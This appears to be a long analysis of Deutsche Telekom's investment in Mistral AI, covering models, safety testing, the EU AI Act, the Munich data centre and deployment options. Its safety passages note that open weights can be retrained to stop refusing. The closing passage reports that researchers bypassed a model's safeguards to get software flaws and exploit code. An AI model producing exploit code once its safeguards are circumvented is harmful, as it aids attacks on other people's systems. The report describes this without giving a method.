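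Custom training also gives Mistral's models no particular advantage, because a customer can instead retrain a Chinese open model, which may be more capable to start with. Mistral has offered other developers' open models on its platform since August, and now lists GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, both of which outscored Large 4 on the Intelligence Index. This is convenient for customers, and suggests that Mistral expects to earn money from service and hosting even when customers use another developer's model.

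The argument about narrow tasks is therefore strong for Telekom in document reading, speech and factory data, but weak in programming and long agent tasks. Large 4 has fewer open rivals among customers who will refuse Chinese models whatever their scores, though Meta's Muse Spark Open matched the preview's 25 points on the new index.

### What customers have reported

Mistral's customers include Airbus, ASML and HSBC, so it can pass a large company's purchasing checks. The customer list doesn't indicate how many people at those companies use the models or whether their work has improved.

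The testimonials Mistral published in August contain no measurements. Rodolphe Saadé, who heads the shipping group CMA CGM, said that thousands of its employees were already getting Mistral's tools and that customer care was becoming faster and more reliable, but he did not say by how much. The heads of ASML and the travel-technology company Amadeus mostly praised Mistral's plans for European computing capacity. ASML is a large shareholder in Mistral, so its praise is not independent.

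Booz Allen, an American consulting firm, tried Large 4 on its own collection of source code with security flaws. It reported that the model found as large a share of the flaws as other leading cybersecurity models, at an attractive cost. The published statement gives neither the share nor the cost.

A German manufacturer would learn more from a trial that compared Mistral's model with the company's existing method and with a rival model on the same files, measuring how long the job took and how many errors staff had to correct. T-Systems could run such trials with its first customers. Without them, buyers have to rely on general tests that may not resemble their work, or on their own pilot projects.

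### Safety testing and the AI Act

Before releasing the weights of Large 4, Mistral gave security companies, selected partners and state authorities a less restricted version and asked them to look for dangerous behaviour. It then reported that the final model refused 96.6% of the cybersecurity questions in three public collections of harmful requests. Mistral measured refusal rates of 94% for Kimi K3, 87% for GLM-5.3 and 51% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

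These rates apply to the model as Mistral supplied it. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing, and Mistral cannot prevent that. According to Cornelißen, Mistral acknowledged after the preview that the model could make it easier to attack other people's systems, and promised to improve its safeguards over the coming months. A company that runs its own copy gets those improvements only if it installs the new version. It must also provide its own filters and monitoring, for which Mistral offers Shieldstral. Mistral warned users in its 2025 documentation that its open models were "not tuned for safety".

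The EU's AI Act requires companies that put general-purpose models on the European market to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give product builders the information they need, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of their training data. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaches since August 2026. Mistral's *Models* provides a documentation page for each model, including Large 4.

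Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses a "systemic risk". Small 4, with its Apache licence, probably qualifies for the exemption. Large 4 probably does not, because its licence restricts commercial hosting and its training was probably large enough for the Act to presume a systemic risk. The threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips for roughly two months. At full speed in a common 16-bit number format, they could have done about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Large 4 would have passed the threshold if the chips averaged a fifth of their top speed, and big training runs usually average more than that.

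A developer of such a model must also test it for dangerous abilities, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which Mistral has signed, explains how to meet these duties in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Incident reporting is especially hard for an open model because Mistral cannot see what happens on other people's computers and depends on users to tell it.

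Outside critics have focused on what Mistral keeps private. When it released Large 3 in December 2025, Liesenfeld (2025) objected in the European Open Source AI Index that nobody could properly check the model's performance or legal compliance without documentation of its training data. He called presenting such a model as open source "open-washing". Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* found that Mistral's terms contained some information about training on customers' data but no direct answer to the researchers' question. Customers who run a model on premises, cut off from outside services, avoid the problem with their own data but still cannot find out what data the model was trained on.

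## Why does Telekom want a share in a model developer?

Telekom rents out AI computing time, and Mistral's models could attract customers who lack the expertise to use that computing time without a ready-made model. This motive is weak now, since Telekom says its Munich data centre is sold out, but it would be much stronger if Telekom built more capacity than its present customers can fill. Telekom also works with OpenAI and several other AI companies, so the €100 million investment looks more like one of several hedges than a commitment to Mistral.

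### The Munich data centre

Telekom announced the Industrial AI Cloud with Nvidia in November 2025. It opened the site in Munich's Tucherpark district on 4 February 2026 (Bayerische Staatsregierung, *Gigantische KI-Fabrik eröffnet in München*, 2026). The site is a former bank data centre of about 10,700 square metres, which Telekom gutted and refitted together with Nvidia and the data centre company Polarise, according to Telekom's press release (Kühn, *Germany's first AI factory for industry officially goes into operation in Munich*). Polarise installs and operates the hardware, according to heise online's *Telekom data center to boost German AI performance by half*, and Telekom and its partners are together investing about €1 billion, so Telekom's own share may be well below that.

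The first stage has nearly 10,000 Nvidia chips of two kinds. The B200 is built to work in large groups, which suits it to training and running the biggest models. The RTX PRO 6000 is a cheaper card, better suited to graphics, simulation and smaller models. Telekom has not said how many of each it has.

Telekom's figures for the site's computing power are hard to interpret. Kühn gives 0.5 exaflops, or half a quintillion calculations a second, but just over 220 B200 chips could do that in the 16-bit number format common in AI. Telekom was presumably using a more precise format meant for scientific simulations. The press release also says that all 450 million EU citizens could use a chatbot on the site at the same time. With 45,000 people per chip, that would work only if almost all of them were reading or typing at any given moment.

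The users are mostly industrial companies. Bernhard's *Ausverkauft* lists Siemens, Daimler Truck, the robotics companies Agile Robots and Wandelbots, the chemical-park operator Currenta, the simulation company PhysicsX and Noxtua, which makes AI for lawyers. Ferri Abolhassan, the head of T-Systems, said Daimler Truck could now test new vehicle functions in less than a day, down from seven. Siemens is putting its Simcenter simulation software on the service so smaller manufacturers can use it too.

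A German research project is also training a language model there. Soofi, short for Sovereign Open-Source Foundation Models, aims to build an open model of about 100 billion parameters with a focus on European languages. Seven research institutions and two start-ups are developing the model, and Leibniz University Hannover gave Telekom the contract for the computers after an international tender. The model will be slightly smaller than Mistral Small 4 and about a tenth the size of Large 4. The project is a customer for Telekom's chips, and its model could later become an alternative to Mistral's smaller ones.

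### The expansion of November 2026

On 9 November 2026, ten days before Telekom confirmed the Mistral investment, its chief executive, Tim Höttges, announced an expansion in Munich.

| | First stage | Expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | About €1 billion, including partners' money | Nearly €250 million |
| Chips | Nearly 10,000, B200 and RTX PRO 6000 | B300, doubling the number of chips |
| Power | Whole site estimated at 15 to 20 megawatts in February | Whole site rises to 20 megawatts |
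| Use | Over a third at the opening, sold out by November | Site full once the new chips are in |

According to Bernhard and the dpa report in the Bayerische Staatszeitung, the site will grow to a total of 20 megawatts, but the headline of Schilling's *NVIDIA B300* gives 20 megawatts as the increase. The total is more likely, because heise online had already estimated a supply of 15 to 20 megawatts in February, and Höttges said the expansion would fill the site.

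The number of new chips is less certain. Höttges spoke of going from 10,000 processors to 20,000 at a *Handelsblatt* conference, according to osna.fm's *Telekom Doubles AI Server Power in Munich*. In November, Telekom would not give an exact number or a delivery date. A server with eight B300 chips draws about 14 kilowatts, so 10,000 new chips would need about 17.5 megawatts before cooling, which leaves very little of the 20 megawatts for the chips already there. The price for 10,000 chips would also be low, at €25,000 each compared with €100,000 in the first stage. Some of the difference is because Telekom does not have to convert the building again. But Telekom may be doubling only its high-end chips, in which case it is adding far fewer than 10,000.

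Nvidia has so far supplied all the AI chips that Telekom has described for the site. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said the site would also use chips from the Dresden start-up Sparxity in future, the Bayerische Staatszeitung reports.

### Why Telekom has to keep the chips busy

A data centre costs almost as much when it is idle as when it is busy. If Telekom and its partners spread the first stage's €1 billion over 10,000 chips and five years, each chip costs about €2.28 an hour, before electricity and staff. At the opening, customers were using a third of the site, so each hour they paid for had to cover €6.85. Chips also lose value quickly as Nvidia brings out faster ones, so Telekom cannot make up for an idle year by running them a year longer.

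Abolhassan made the same point at the November press conference. Money, space and even electricity are available, he said, but everyone who offers them asks whether Telekom can earn the money back and find enough use for the chips. "That is sales work, that is pipeline work," Bernhard quotes him as saying. He thought Telekom's long experience of selling to businesses gave it an advantage.

So far Telekom has done well at this. When Telekom presented the project, the federal research minister, Dorothee Bär, said that "the demand for AI computing power is there" (Deutsche Telekom, 2025). Customers then took the remaining two thirds of the capacity within nine months of the opening. TelcoTitans' *DT mulls Munich AI Factory expansion as customers soak up capacity* describes Telekom's growth in this business as "cautious", and Telekom did wait until the chips had sold before it ordered more. Abolhassan,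 who sells the capacity, said he had enough interested customers to equip six or seven more floors "without any problem", though some of them may not sign.

"Sold out" means that customers have booked the chips, which may still sit idle for part of the day. Abolhassan said at the same press conference that customers mainly want the Blackwell chips, while the other class of cards is harder to sell and needs more explaining. He presumably meant the RTX PRO 6000 cards, although Nvidia sells those under the Blackwell name too.

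### What Mistral could add

Most current users have engineers who can rent chips and run their own software on them. Many mid-sized firms can't do this. Abolhassan said it was "not so easy" for them to build an industrial application with a foundation model (a large, general-purpose model). Telekom wants to guide such customers, and Mistral sells much of the software and custom work they would need. A firm that would never rent chips might pay for a program that reads its invoices, and that program would run on Telekom's chips. This work would also be steadier than a training job such as Soofi's, after which Telekom has to find another customer for the chips.

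It takes a lot of use to pay for the computers, though. The eight B300 chips that the full version of Large 4 needs would cost about €18 an hour at the first stage's cost per chip. At Mistral's price of $2.10 per million tokens written, the model would have to write about 10 million tokens an hour, day and night, to cover that, or roughly 20,000 one-page summaries an hour. If offices used it only 40 hours a week, they would need more than 80,000 summaries an hour. Charges for the tokens it reads would lower these numbers, while electricity, staff and Mistral's share of the income would raise them. One mid-sized firm could not keep such a machine busy, but Telekom could share it among many firms.

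With Munich full, however, any chip running a Mistral model is one Telekom cannot rent to Siemens or Daimler Truck. Mistral's models would be worth the space only if they earned more per hour than the next customer would pay. They might, because a supplier can usually charge more for a finished service than for the computers it runs on, but neither company has published prices for such a service. The expansion won't leave much spare capacity either, if Abolhassan's list of interested customers is as long as he says.

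The RTX PRO cards are a possible exception. Each has 96 gigabytes of memory, enough for any of the three Ministral models, and three or four could hold Small 4. Small models that read invoices or summarize calls might therefore fill the cards that Telekom finds hardest to sell. But Telekom can already run Small 4 without paying Mistral, and it could run other developers' small models on the same cards.

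Telekom may have been offering Mistral's models in Munich before it bought the shares. Abolhassan said 40 models were available there, but Bernhard's report does not name them. They quite likely include Mistral's, since Telekom already uses Small 4 for its call-summary service. But that service runs in T Cloud, Telekom's general cloud, so it does not prove that the Munich site offers the model to customers.

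### The gigafactory Telekom has not decided to build

Finding customers would be much harder if Telekom built an AI gigafactory, the EU's name for a very large AI data centre. The EU opened a tender on 30 July 2026 for up to seven of them. According to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), four would have at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three at least 100,000. Even the smaller ones would have nearly four times as many chips as Munich would with 20,000. The Rhein-Zeitung's *Digitale Souveränität* (2026) named Telekom and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the retail group that owns Lidl, among the contenders.

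In its launch announcement, Deutsche Telekom called the Munich data centre independent of the EU project, and Bavaria's premier, Markus Söder, has praised the centre as an investment made without state money.

Public bodies would be customers of a gigafactory. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which buys supercomputers for the EU and participating countries, runs the tender. Its announcement, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), explains that the Joint Undertaking and several of those countries will jointly buy computing time from the winners. The EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform calls this "a strong public anchor" for a much larger private investment.

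Höttges thinks the guaranteed public demand is too small. On 9 November, he said operators had first expected 30 to 35% use, apparently meaning use guaranteed by public buyers. But the percentage applied only to the computing part of the project, he said, so operators would in effect get 10 to 15% at most. He also objected to the requirement that operators hold 60% of their capacity for public bodies. According to Bernhard, he said, "Our investors cannot finance that at the moment."

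Together the two conditions would be expensive. If public bodies used only the 10 to 15% and the operator could not sell the rest of their 60%, customers would be paying for only 50 to 55% of the site, even if companies took all of the remaining 40%. At Munich's cost per chip, each paid chip-hour would have to cover more than €4 in costs, nearly twice as much as in a full data centre. The loss would be smaller if the rules let operators rent out reserved chips that public bodies did not need.

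The percentages are Höttges's own, but the published budget supports his general complaint. The headline investment is €30 billion, while Open Future puts the EU's firm commitment at about €1 billion, which member states are expected to match. The combined €2 billion is about 7% of the total, or less than €300 million per site if the EU builds all seven. Further EU money depends on the bloc's next long-term budget. The Rhein-Zeitung reports almost €10 billion in public funding, which probably includes that later money. This €10 billion would cover about a third of the investment, close to the share Höttges says operators originally expected.

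A site in Germany would also need German public money. EuroHPC JU's answers to bidders cite a rule under which member states commit to financing their share of any gigafactory selected on their territory.

As of 9 November, Telekom had not decided whether to invest in an AI gigafactory. Höttges said any Telekom site would be in Bavaria and could exceed 100 megawatts, and that land and electricity were not the obstacle. He thinks Germany needs a gigafactory but Telekom does not, and that Telekom would want one only if it could make money. The deadline for bids was originally 12 November, but EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now lists 3 December 2026 and 4 February 2027.

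Mistral would be much more useful to Telekom in a gigafactory than it is in its Munich data centre. Höttges told the *Handelsblatt* conference that demand for a gigafactory could come only from government clients and from industrial applications that use companies' own production data, osna.fm reports. Telekom and Mistral both want to serve these markets. If T-Systems spent 2027 selling Mistral's models there, Telekom would have a better idea of how much capacity customers need before it spent billions on a gigafactory.

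### One partner among several

Telekom has made arrangements with many other AI companies and projects, and some of them overlap with what Mistral does.

| Partner | Connection with Telekom |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agreement of December 2025 to bring AI services to millions of people in Europe |
| Soofi | Trains its language model in Munich |
| German federal government | AI platform for public administration |
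| SAP, German business software | Supplies the software for Telekom's "Deutschland stack" |
| ServiceNow, American workflow software | T-Systems runs and sells its AI platform on T Cloud |
| PhysicsX, AI for engineering simulation | Customer in Munich and part of the service's software |
| Black Forest Labs, German image models | T.Capital holds shares |
| Nscale, British AI data centres | T.Capital holds shares |
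| Quantum Systems, German drones | T.Capital holds shares; early partner of the Industrial AI Cloud |

The "Deutschland stack" takes its name from a federal plan to give public authorities computer systems that use open standards and do not depend on foreign suppliers. T-Systems provides the infrastructure, and SAP provides the business and AI applications. SAP is therefore already the main software supplier for any public authority that buys the stack, and Mistral's models would have to fit in with SAP's programs or replace some of them.

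Telekom's early 2026 deal with the American company ServiceNow is the closest to what commentators expect with Mistral. In Telekom's press release, Langkamp describes how T-Systems sells ServiceNow's AI platform together with advice, installation, licences and hosting. The release mentions no purchase of shares. In the same release, Abolhassan said that Telekom's AI stack, its combination of computers and software, was "open to all interested parties", which is hard to reconcile with giving any one model developer a special place.

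PhysicsX overlaps more directly with the physics AI of Mistral's Munich office. At the opening, PhysicsX's chief executive, Jacomo Corbo, called his company "a linchpin part" of the Industrial AI Cloud's software. If a car supplier asked T-Systems for a faster crash simulation, T-Systems could now offer PhysicsX, Siemens or Mistral.

There is some evidence that Telekom is really committed to Mistral. Abolhassan, whose staff would do the selling, spoke publicly about the investment, so it was more than a financial decision by T.Capital. Höttges also doubts that German industry will produce its own language model, since the country has no company to rival OpenAI or Anthropic. If Telekom wants shares in a European developer of general models, it has to look abroad, and Mistral is an obvious choice. There is also a precedent for a company in T.Capital's portfolio being a partner of the data centre.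 Fierce Network's *DT and Nvidia build sovereign Industrial AI Cloud* listed Quantum Systems in 2025 among about ten companies already on board, but the same list included Perplexity, an American AI search company.

The investment is easier to explain as a hedge. Nobody knows yet whether most of the profit in AI will go to the owners of computers, the developers of models or the companies that build products with them. Telekom has invested in all three: in computers through the Munich data centre and Nscale, in models through Mistral and Black Forest Labs, and in products through Decagon, which makes customer-service agents. Nscale and Mistral compete with Telekom to some extent, because both rent out AI computing capacity or plan to. Backing competitors makes little sense as a way to support the Munich data centre, but it would let Telekom profit whichever company wins the customer.

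The amounts invested also support this explanation. Telekom and its partners have committed about €1.25 billion to the Munich site, more than twelve times what T.Capital paid for its Mistral shares. If Mistral became ten times as valuable and issued no more shares, Telekom's stake would be worth about €1 billion, roughly the cost of the site's first stage. If Mistral failed, Telekom could run another developer's models on the site's chips.

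## How could Mistral's models reach a German customer through Telekom?

Telekom and Mistral have not described a joint product. On the day of the announcement, Telekom said only that the cooperation would build on its own AI infrastructure and Mistral's growing presence in Germany, according to trend's *Deutsche Telekom investiert 100 Mio. in Mistral* (2026). Technically, a customer could run Mistral's models on its own machines, in Telekom's data centres, in Mistral's data centres or in an American cloud. T-Systems already sells Mistral Small 4 from Telekom's computers in Germany, but does not yet list Large 4.

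### Four places to run a model

| Where the model runs | Who holds the data | Who runs the model | Who can switch it off | Who earns money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's own machines | Customer | Customer, or T-Systems under contract | Customer | Hardware supplier; T-Systems for its work; Mistral if it sells support or software |
| Telekom's data centres | Telekom, during processing | T-Systems | Telekom; Mistral too, if the model needs its licence | Telekom; Mistral for licensed models |
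| Mistral's data centres | Mistral | Mistral | Mistral | Mistral; Telekom if it resells the service |
| American cloud | Microsoft, Amazon or Google | The cloud company | The cloud company; Mistral by withdrawing the model | The cloud company and Mistral; Telekom if it resells the service |

The last column is partly inference, because the companies have published no contract.

A customer that runs the model itself has the most control. It downloads the weights and loads them into a serving program, which queues users' requests and passes them to the chips. Mistral AI's *Self-Deployment* recommends a free program called vLLM. Mistral also sells finished products that run on customers' own computers, such as the self-hosted edition of its business assistant, described in Mistral AI's *Is le Chat Enterprise only SaaS*. T-Systems offers on-premises hosting on request, according to T-Systems'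 *Plans & Pricing*, so Telekom could install and maintain a model without the customer's data leaving the building. Telekom would then earn money only from its staff's work, because the model wouldn't run on Telekom's chips.

Mistral said in August that most of its customers run its models "inside their own data centers and cloud environments" (Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026)). The phrase also covers cloud capacity rented from Amazon or Microsoft, so most of these customers may not own the computers they use.

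Commentators expect Mistral's models to reach customers through Telekom's own data centres, and part of that route exists. T-Systems' *Models Comparison* listed 39 models in early November, 19 on T Cloud in Germany and 20 on Microsoft's or Google's computers. (Some models appear twice because long prompts cost more.) Ferri Abolhassan may have meant this catalogue when he spoke of 40 models in the Munich data centre. If so, about half of them do not run on Telekom's machines.

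Small 4 costs €0.60 per million tokens read and €1.20 per million written on this service. Summarising a 20-page report would cost about two thirds of a cent, roughly four times what Mistral charges for the same model. T-Systems charges only about a third as much for GPT-OSS 120B, an open OpenAI model of almost exactly the same size, so hosting costs don't explain the price. Because Small 4's licence lets anyone sell access to it, T-Systems does not have to share the revenue with Mistral.

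Large 4's licence, however, requires T-Systems to have a contract with Mistral before selling open access to the model. T-Systems currently offers GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, to customers who want a large open model hosted in Germany. Adding Large 4 would be a quick and fairly cheap first product for the partnership, but neither company has said it will do this.

Björn Weidenmüller, who leads AI factory sales at T-Systems, told Dutch IT Channel in June (*T-Systems kiest voor het partner-ecosysteem bij uitrol AI Cloud*) that Nvidia pays for the chips in Munich, while T-Systems has the exclusive right to use, operate and market them. He said T-Systems has full operating control, although the data centre company Polarise installs and runs the hardware. If Nvidia does pay for the chips, Telekom has much less of its own money at risk in Munich than the €1 billion price suggests. The terms of the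 arrangement between Nvidia and T-Systems are not public.

If the customer uses Mistral's own computers, Telekom is not technically necessary, but it could still sell the service, add it to the customer's existing bill and connect it to the customer's systems. Mistral's regional endpoints, which became generally available in August, let customers choose whether their requests go to computers in Europe or the United States. Customers cannot choose Germany specifically, and Mistral reserves the right to make limited transfers to subcontractors outside the chosen region.

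Finally, Mistral's models are available on Microsoft Azure, Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI, Snowflake, IBM's watsonx and the French cloud Outscale (Mistral AI's *Deployment*). On Azure, customers can pay by the token or rent the chips that run a model (Mistral AI's *Azure AI*). Using Azure is convenient for a company whose records are already there, but it gives an American company control of the computers, which affects foreign governments' legal access to the data.

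T-Systems has sold a Mistral model that ran on Google's cloud. Its *Available Models* listed the model, Mistral Medium 3, in August 2026. For the open models it ran on its own machines, T-Systems promised that it would not store customers' data and that nobody at Telekom could view it. But it forwarded requests for Medium 3 to Google, which could use subcontractors worldwide. A German customer could therefore buy a French model from a German company and have an American company process the data. T-Systems had removed Medium 3 by November, but the example shows why a buyer should ask where each model runs, whoever sells it.

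### From a model to a working system

Suppose a machine builder with 2,000 employees wants its service technicians to be able to ask questions about 100,000 pages of manuals and old repair reports. T-Systems and Mistral already sell most of the components for such a system. T-Systems would be the integrator, the firm that turns a model into a tool the technicians can use.

The company and T-Systems would start by choosing a few candidate models. All the models on T-Systems' service use the same kind of connection as OpenAI's, according to T-Systems' *AI Foundation Services*, so a programmer can switch between them by changing a name in the settings. If the company picks a standard model, Mistral has no more work to do at this step, because it has already trained the model and published the documentation.

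T-Systems would then connect the model to the documents, usually through retrieval. A program cuts the documents into short passages, and a small "embedding" model turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a technician asks why a pump is losing pressure, the program turns the question into a list too, finds the passages with the most similar lists, and gives them to the language model with the question. The model answers from those passages, and the program can show the technician which documents they came from.

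The computing for this step costs almost nothing. At about 500 tokens a page, the archive comes to 50 million tokens, and T-Systems' cheapest embedding models would process it for €2.50, at €0.05 per million tokens. If every page were a scan, Mistral's document reader would add about $400. The expensive part is the labor of sorting out the archive, for example when half the repair reports are in an old database or only one of three versions of a manual is correct. T Cloud Public's ready-made retrieval service and chat program save some programming, but people still have to do this sorting.

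Many customers need nothing more, but some also need to adapt the model, for example because it keeps misreading their technicians' abbreviations. Mistral's engineers are best placed to do this because they know how the company trained the original. Retraining suits habits and vocabulary better than facts, which change. If the customer replaces a valve, it can swap one page in the archive in minutes, whereas a retrained model might go on recommending the old part. A custom model usually also needs reserved chips, because a shared service runs the same weights for everybody.

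Somebody has to test the system before the technicians rely on it. T-Systems could collect 300 real questions whose answers the company knows, run them through each candidate model and have experienced technicians mark the results. The set should include questions whose answers are not in the archive, since a made-up torque setting is worse than a reply that nothing was found. Mistral would get involved if the errors came from the model rather than the search.

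The integrator and the customer are responsible for access control. The machine builder may have promised a car maker that only six people will see its drawings. Because a model can't reliably withhold text it has been given, the search program has to check the technician's permissions before passing any passage to the model. T-Systems would connect the search program to the company's user directory and test whether someone without permission can obtain the drawings through cleverly worded questions.

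Once the system is in use, T-Systems would watch for breakdowns and slow answers, and the machine builder would check for wrong ones. The standard service guarantee covers only whether the connection is available, not how fast answers arrive. For speed, T-Systems suggests reserved hardware with negotiated terms. Because T-Systems does not store what customers send to its own models, the machine builder must keep its own logs if it wants to trace a bad answer later.

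Mistral keeps updating its models. It deprecated Large 3 after eleven months, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3* (2025). An open licence does not help a customer whose host drops the model. Between August and November, T-Systems dropped the open models Llama 3.3 70B and GLM 5.2 from its list, although their licences would have let it keep them. A customer who depends on a particular version should therefore ask for a minimum availability period in the contract. Each new version also means repeating the 300 questions.

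T-Systems would do most of the work and collect most of the money in this example. Its smallest plan requires €1,000 of token spending a month, enough for about 150,000 summaries of 20-page reports, so even the machine builder might pay for tokens it never uses. If the customer used Small 4, Mistral might earn nothing unless it also sold the customer a custom model or support. Mistral therefore has a reason to seek a partnership contract and to steer customers towards Large 4 or its business software.

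T-Systems could also reach many firms at once through software they already use. In June 2026, it announced a partnership with SupplyOn, a supply-chain platform that connects 140,000 industrial companies, according to WebWire's *T-Systems and SupplyOn Bring AI to Europe's Supply Chains*. SupplyOn is connecting its platform to the Industrial AI Cloud so that AI agents can take over routine tasks. If Mistral's models ran inside such a platform, a small supplier could use them without choosing a model or hiring an integrator.

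### How much memory a model needs

To run the model in its own building, the machine builder would first need chips with enough memory to hold all of the model's weights. The memory required is the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. At one byte each, Large 4's 1.05 trillion parameters need 1,050 gigabytes.

Developers often train models with two bytes per parameter and then round the parameters to one byte or less, which at least halves the memory they take up. A byte can represent 256 different values and two bytes 65,536, so rounding loses some precision, but careful rounding usually makes the answers only slightly worse.

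Nvidia's specifications list 180 gigabytes of memory for each B200 chip in an eight-chip system and up to 288 for each B300, so a B200 system has 1,440 gigabytes and a B300 system about 2,304. The table shows how much memory would be left after loading three of Mistral's models. Nvidia's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512* gives the size of Large 3.

| Model | Bytes per parameter | Weights, in gigabytes | Left on eight B200s | Left on eight B300s |
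|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large 4 | 2 | 2,100 | Does not fit | 204 |
| Large 4 | 1 | 1,050 | 390 | 1,254 |
| Large 3 | 2 | 1,350 | 90 | 954 |
| Large 3 | 1 | 675 | 765 | 1,629 |
| Small 4 | 2 | 238 | 1,202 | 2,066 |
| Small 4 | 1 | 119 | 1,321 | 2,185 |

The leftover memory limits how many conversations a system can handle at once, because the model stores intermediate results for each one, and these grow with the length of the text. Assuming a long document takes up 5 gigabytes, a B200 system running Large 4 at one byte could handle 78 at once and a B300 system about 250. At two bytes, the B300 system could handle only 40. The ratios between these numbers would be the same for any document size.

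Few mid-sized companies will buy such a machine. At the Munich site's average of about €100,000 per chip, including the building, eight chips cost about €800,000. A hospital that cannot tolerate an outage would also need a backup system, plus power, cooling and staff for both. Large companies can afford this, and so can Telekom. It reserved about 130 eight-chip B200 systems in Munich for the Soofi language model alone, according to Deutsche Telekom (2025), and each could hold Large 4 at one byte per parameter.

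A host also gains from sharing, because all 1,050 gigabytes have to stay loaded whether one person is asking questions or 200 are.

Small 4, by contrast, can fit on a single RTX PRO 6000 card. NVIDIA's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B* notes that Mistral also offers a version with half a byte per parameter. This version would take up about 60 gigabytes, leaving some room on the card for conversations. The machine builder could put the card in an ordinary server. If Small 4 passed the 300-question test, the company could keep everything in house at modest cost, and Telekom would install and maintain the system.

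The customers most likely to need Telekom's chips are those that want a large model but are too small to keep one in constant use on their own.

### Mistral's own data centres

Mistral also wants to host customers through Mistral Compute, which rents out chips and runs models on them. One data centre is operating outside Paris and another is under construction in Sweden, according to Mealha. Mistral trained Large 4 in its own European data centres, as Franzen reported, so it already has several thousand chips there.

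Mistral has paid for the sites partly with debt, including the $830 million loan for the one near Paris, and it sold capacity to European industrial groups before it existed, TNW reported. Lenders like such advance sales because they can see where the repayments will come from. Microsoft, which sells Mistral's models on Azure, has also agreed to fund capacity in Mistral's European network and so will help pay for a competing cloud.

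Mistral plans to have up to 1 gigawatt of capacity by 2030, 50 times the capacity of Telekom's Munich site after its expansion. The Munich site will have cost about €1.25 billion for 20 megawatts, and at that rate a gigawatt would cost more than €60 billion. Large new sites should be cheaper than a converted bank building, but even at half the price Mistral would need about ten times what it raised in the Series D. The €4 billion it is already spending would pay for roughly 64 megawatts at Munich's cost. Because the target is "up to" 1 gigawatt, Mistral could build much less and still meet it.

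Mealha quotes Arthur Mensch as saying that the computing power Mistral owns will grow "around 100% in the next five years", which would only double it. To reach a gigawatt at that rate, Mistral would need to have about 500 megawatts today, far more than its spending could have bought. Mensch had just said that Mistral wanted to rely fully on its own capacity, so he may have meant that the share of its computing power that it owns would rise to about 100%.

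Mistral uses European Compute Units to address part of the financing problem. Large companies and institutions commit to buying capacity for several years, and Mistral uses their combined commitments to decide what to build and where. Each participant receives units that it can spend on any of Mistral Compute's products as its needs change. Mistral argues that no participant could secure infrastructure on this scale alone. It has not published a price per unit or a minimum term, or said whether customers can sell units they don't need.

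A company that commits to the units for five years will have capacity if chips remain hard to get. But the cost of running a model of given ability has been falling fast, so a company that fixed its price in 2026 could be paying well above the market rate by 2029. It would also depend on Mistral finishing the data centres on time. A large manufacturer can take these risks more easily than a mid-sized one, so the scheme probably won't reach most of the customers Telekom has in mind.

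Mistral also uses its computers to run the Chinese models on its platform. The first, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, was added in August, and by mid-November Mistral had deprecated it in favour of newer ones. When Mistral runs such a model, the customer's text goes to Mistral's data centre, not to China. The developer supplied the weights but does not run them. The model's answers can still reflect whatever it learned in training, including any political bias, so customers should test for bias as they would for errors.

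### Where the two companies compete

T-Systems and Mistral now sell the same Chinese models to the same kind of customer. For GLM 5.3, T-Systems charges €1.40 per million input tokens and €4.40 per million output tokens. Mistral charges $1.40 and $4.40, which is roughly an eighth cheaper. T-Systems also listed all three third-party models that Mistral featured in November.

Telekom and Mistral also compete for large manufacturers, and both offer guaranteed service, European data centres and help with installation. BMW and Siemens Energy already work directly with Mistral's staff in Munich, and such a company could commit to European Compute Units without renting from Telekom. Siemens and Daimler Truck, which use Telekom's chips, would be natural sales targets for Mistral.

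But neither company can serve every customer. Telekom's Munich data centre is full. Tim Höttges said a third stage was being planned, but Bernhard reported no date for it. If a customer wanted to train a large model next spring, T-Systems could send the work to Mistral's site near Paris and keep the parts that have to stay in Germany. Telekom has a data centre and a large installation staff in Germany, which Mistral lacks.

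A sensible division of work would have Mistral serve the biggest companies and train large models, while T-Systems hosted models for mid-sized firms and public bodies and installed them on customers' own machines. Mistral would earn a licence fee each time T-Systems sold Large 4. But both companies want to grow in hosting. If Mistral builds close to a gigawatt of data-centre capacity, it will need customers to fill it, and could then undercut T-Systems on Mistral's own models, as it already does on Small 4. T-Systems would be wise to agree with Mistral on the price of Large 4, and on how long it may sell the model, before building products on it.

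## Would the partnership make customers less dependent on the United States?

A Mistral model running in Munich, or on a customer's own computers, would keep working if the US government cut off foreign access to American AI services. But the chips it runs on, and some of their software, would still be American. The question of dependence became urgent in June 2026, when the US government barred foreigners from using two new Anthropic models.

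### The restriction of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the company to suspend access for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

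The government acted after Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could do the same, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

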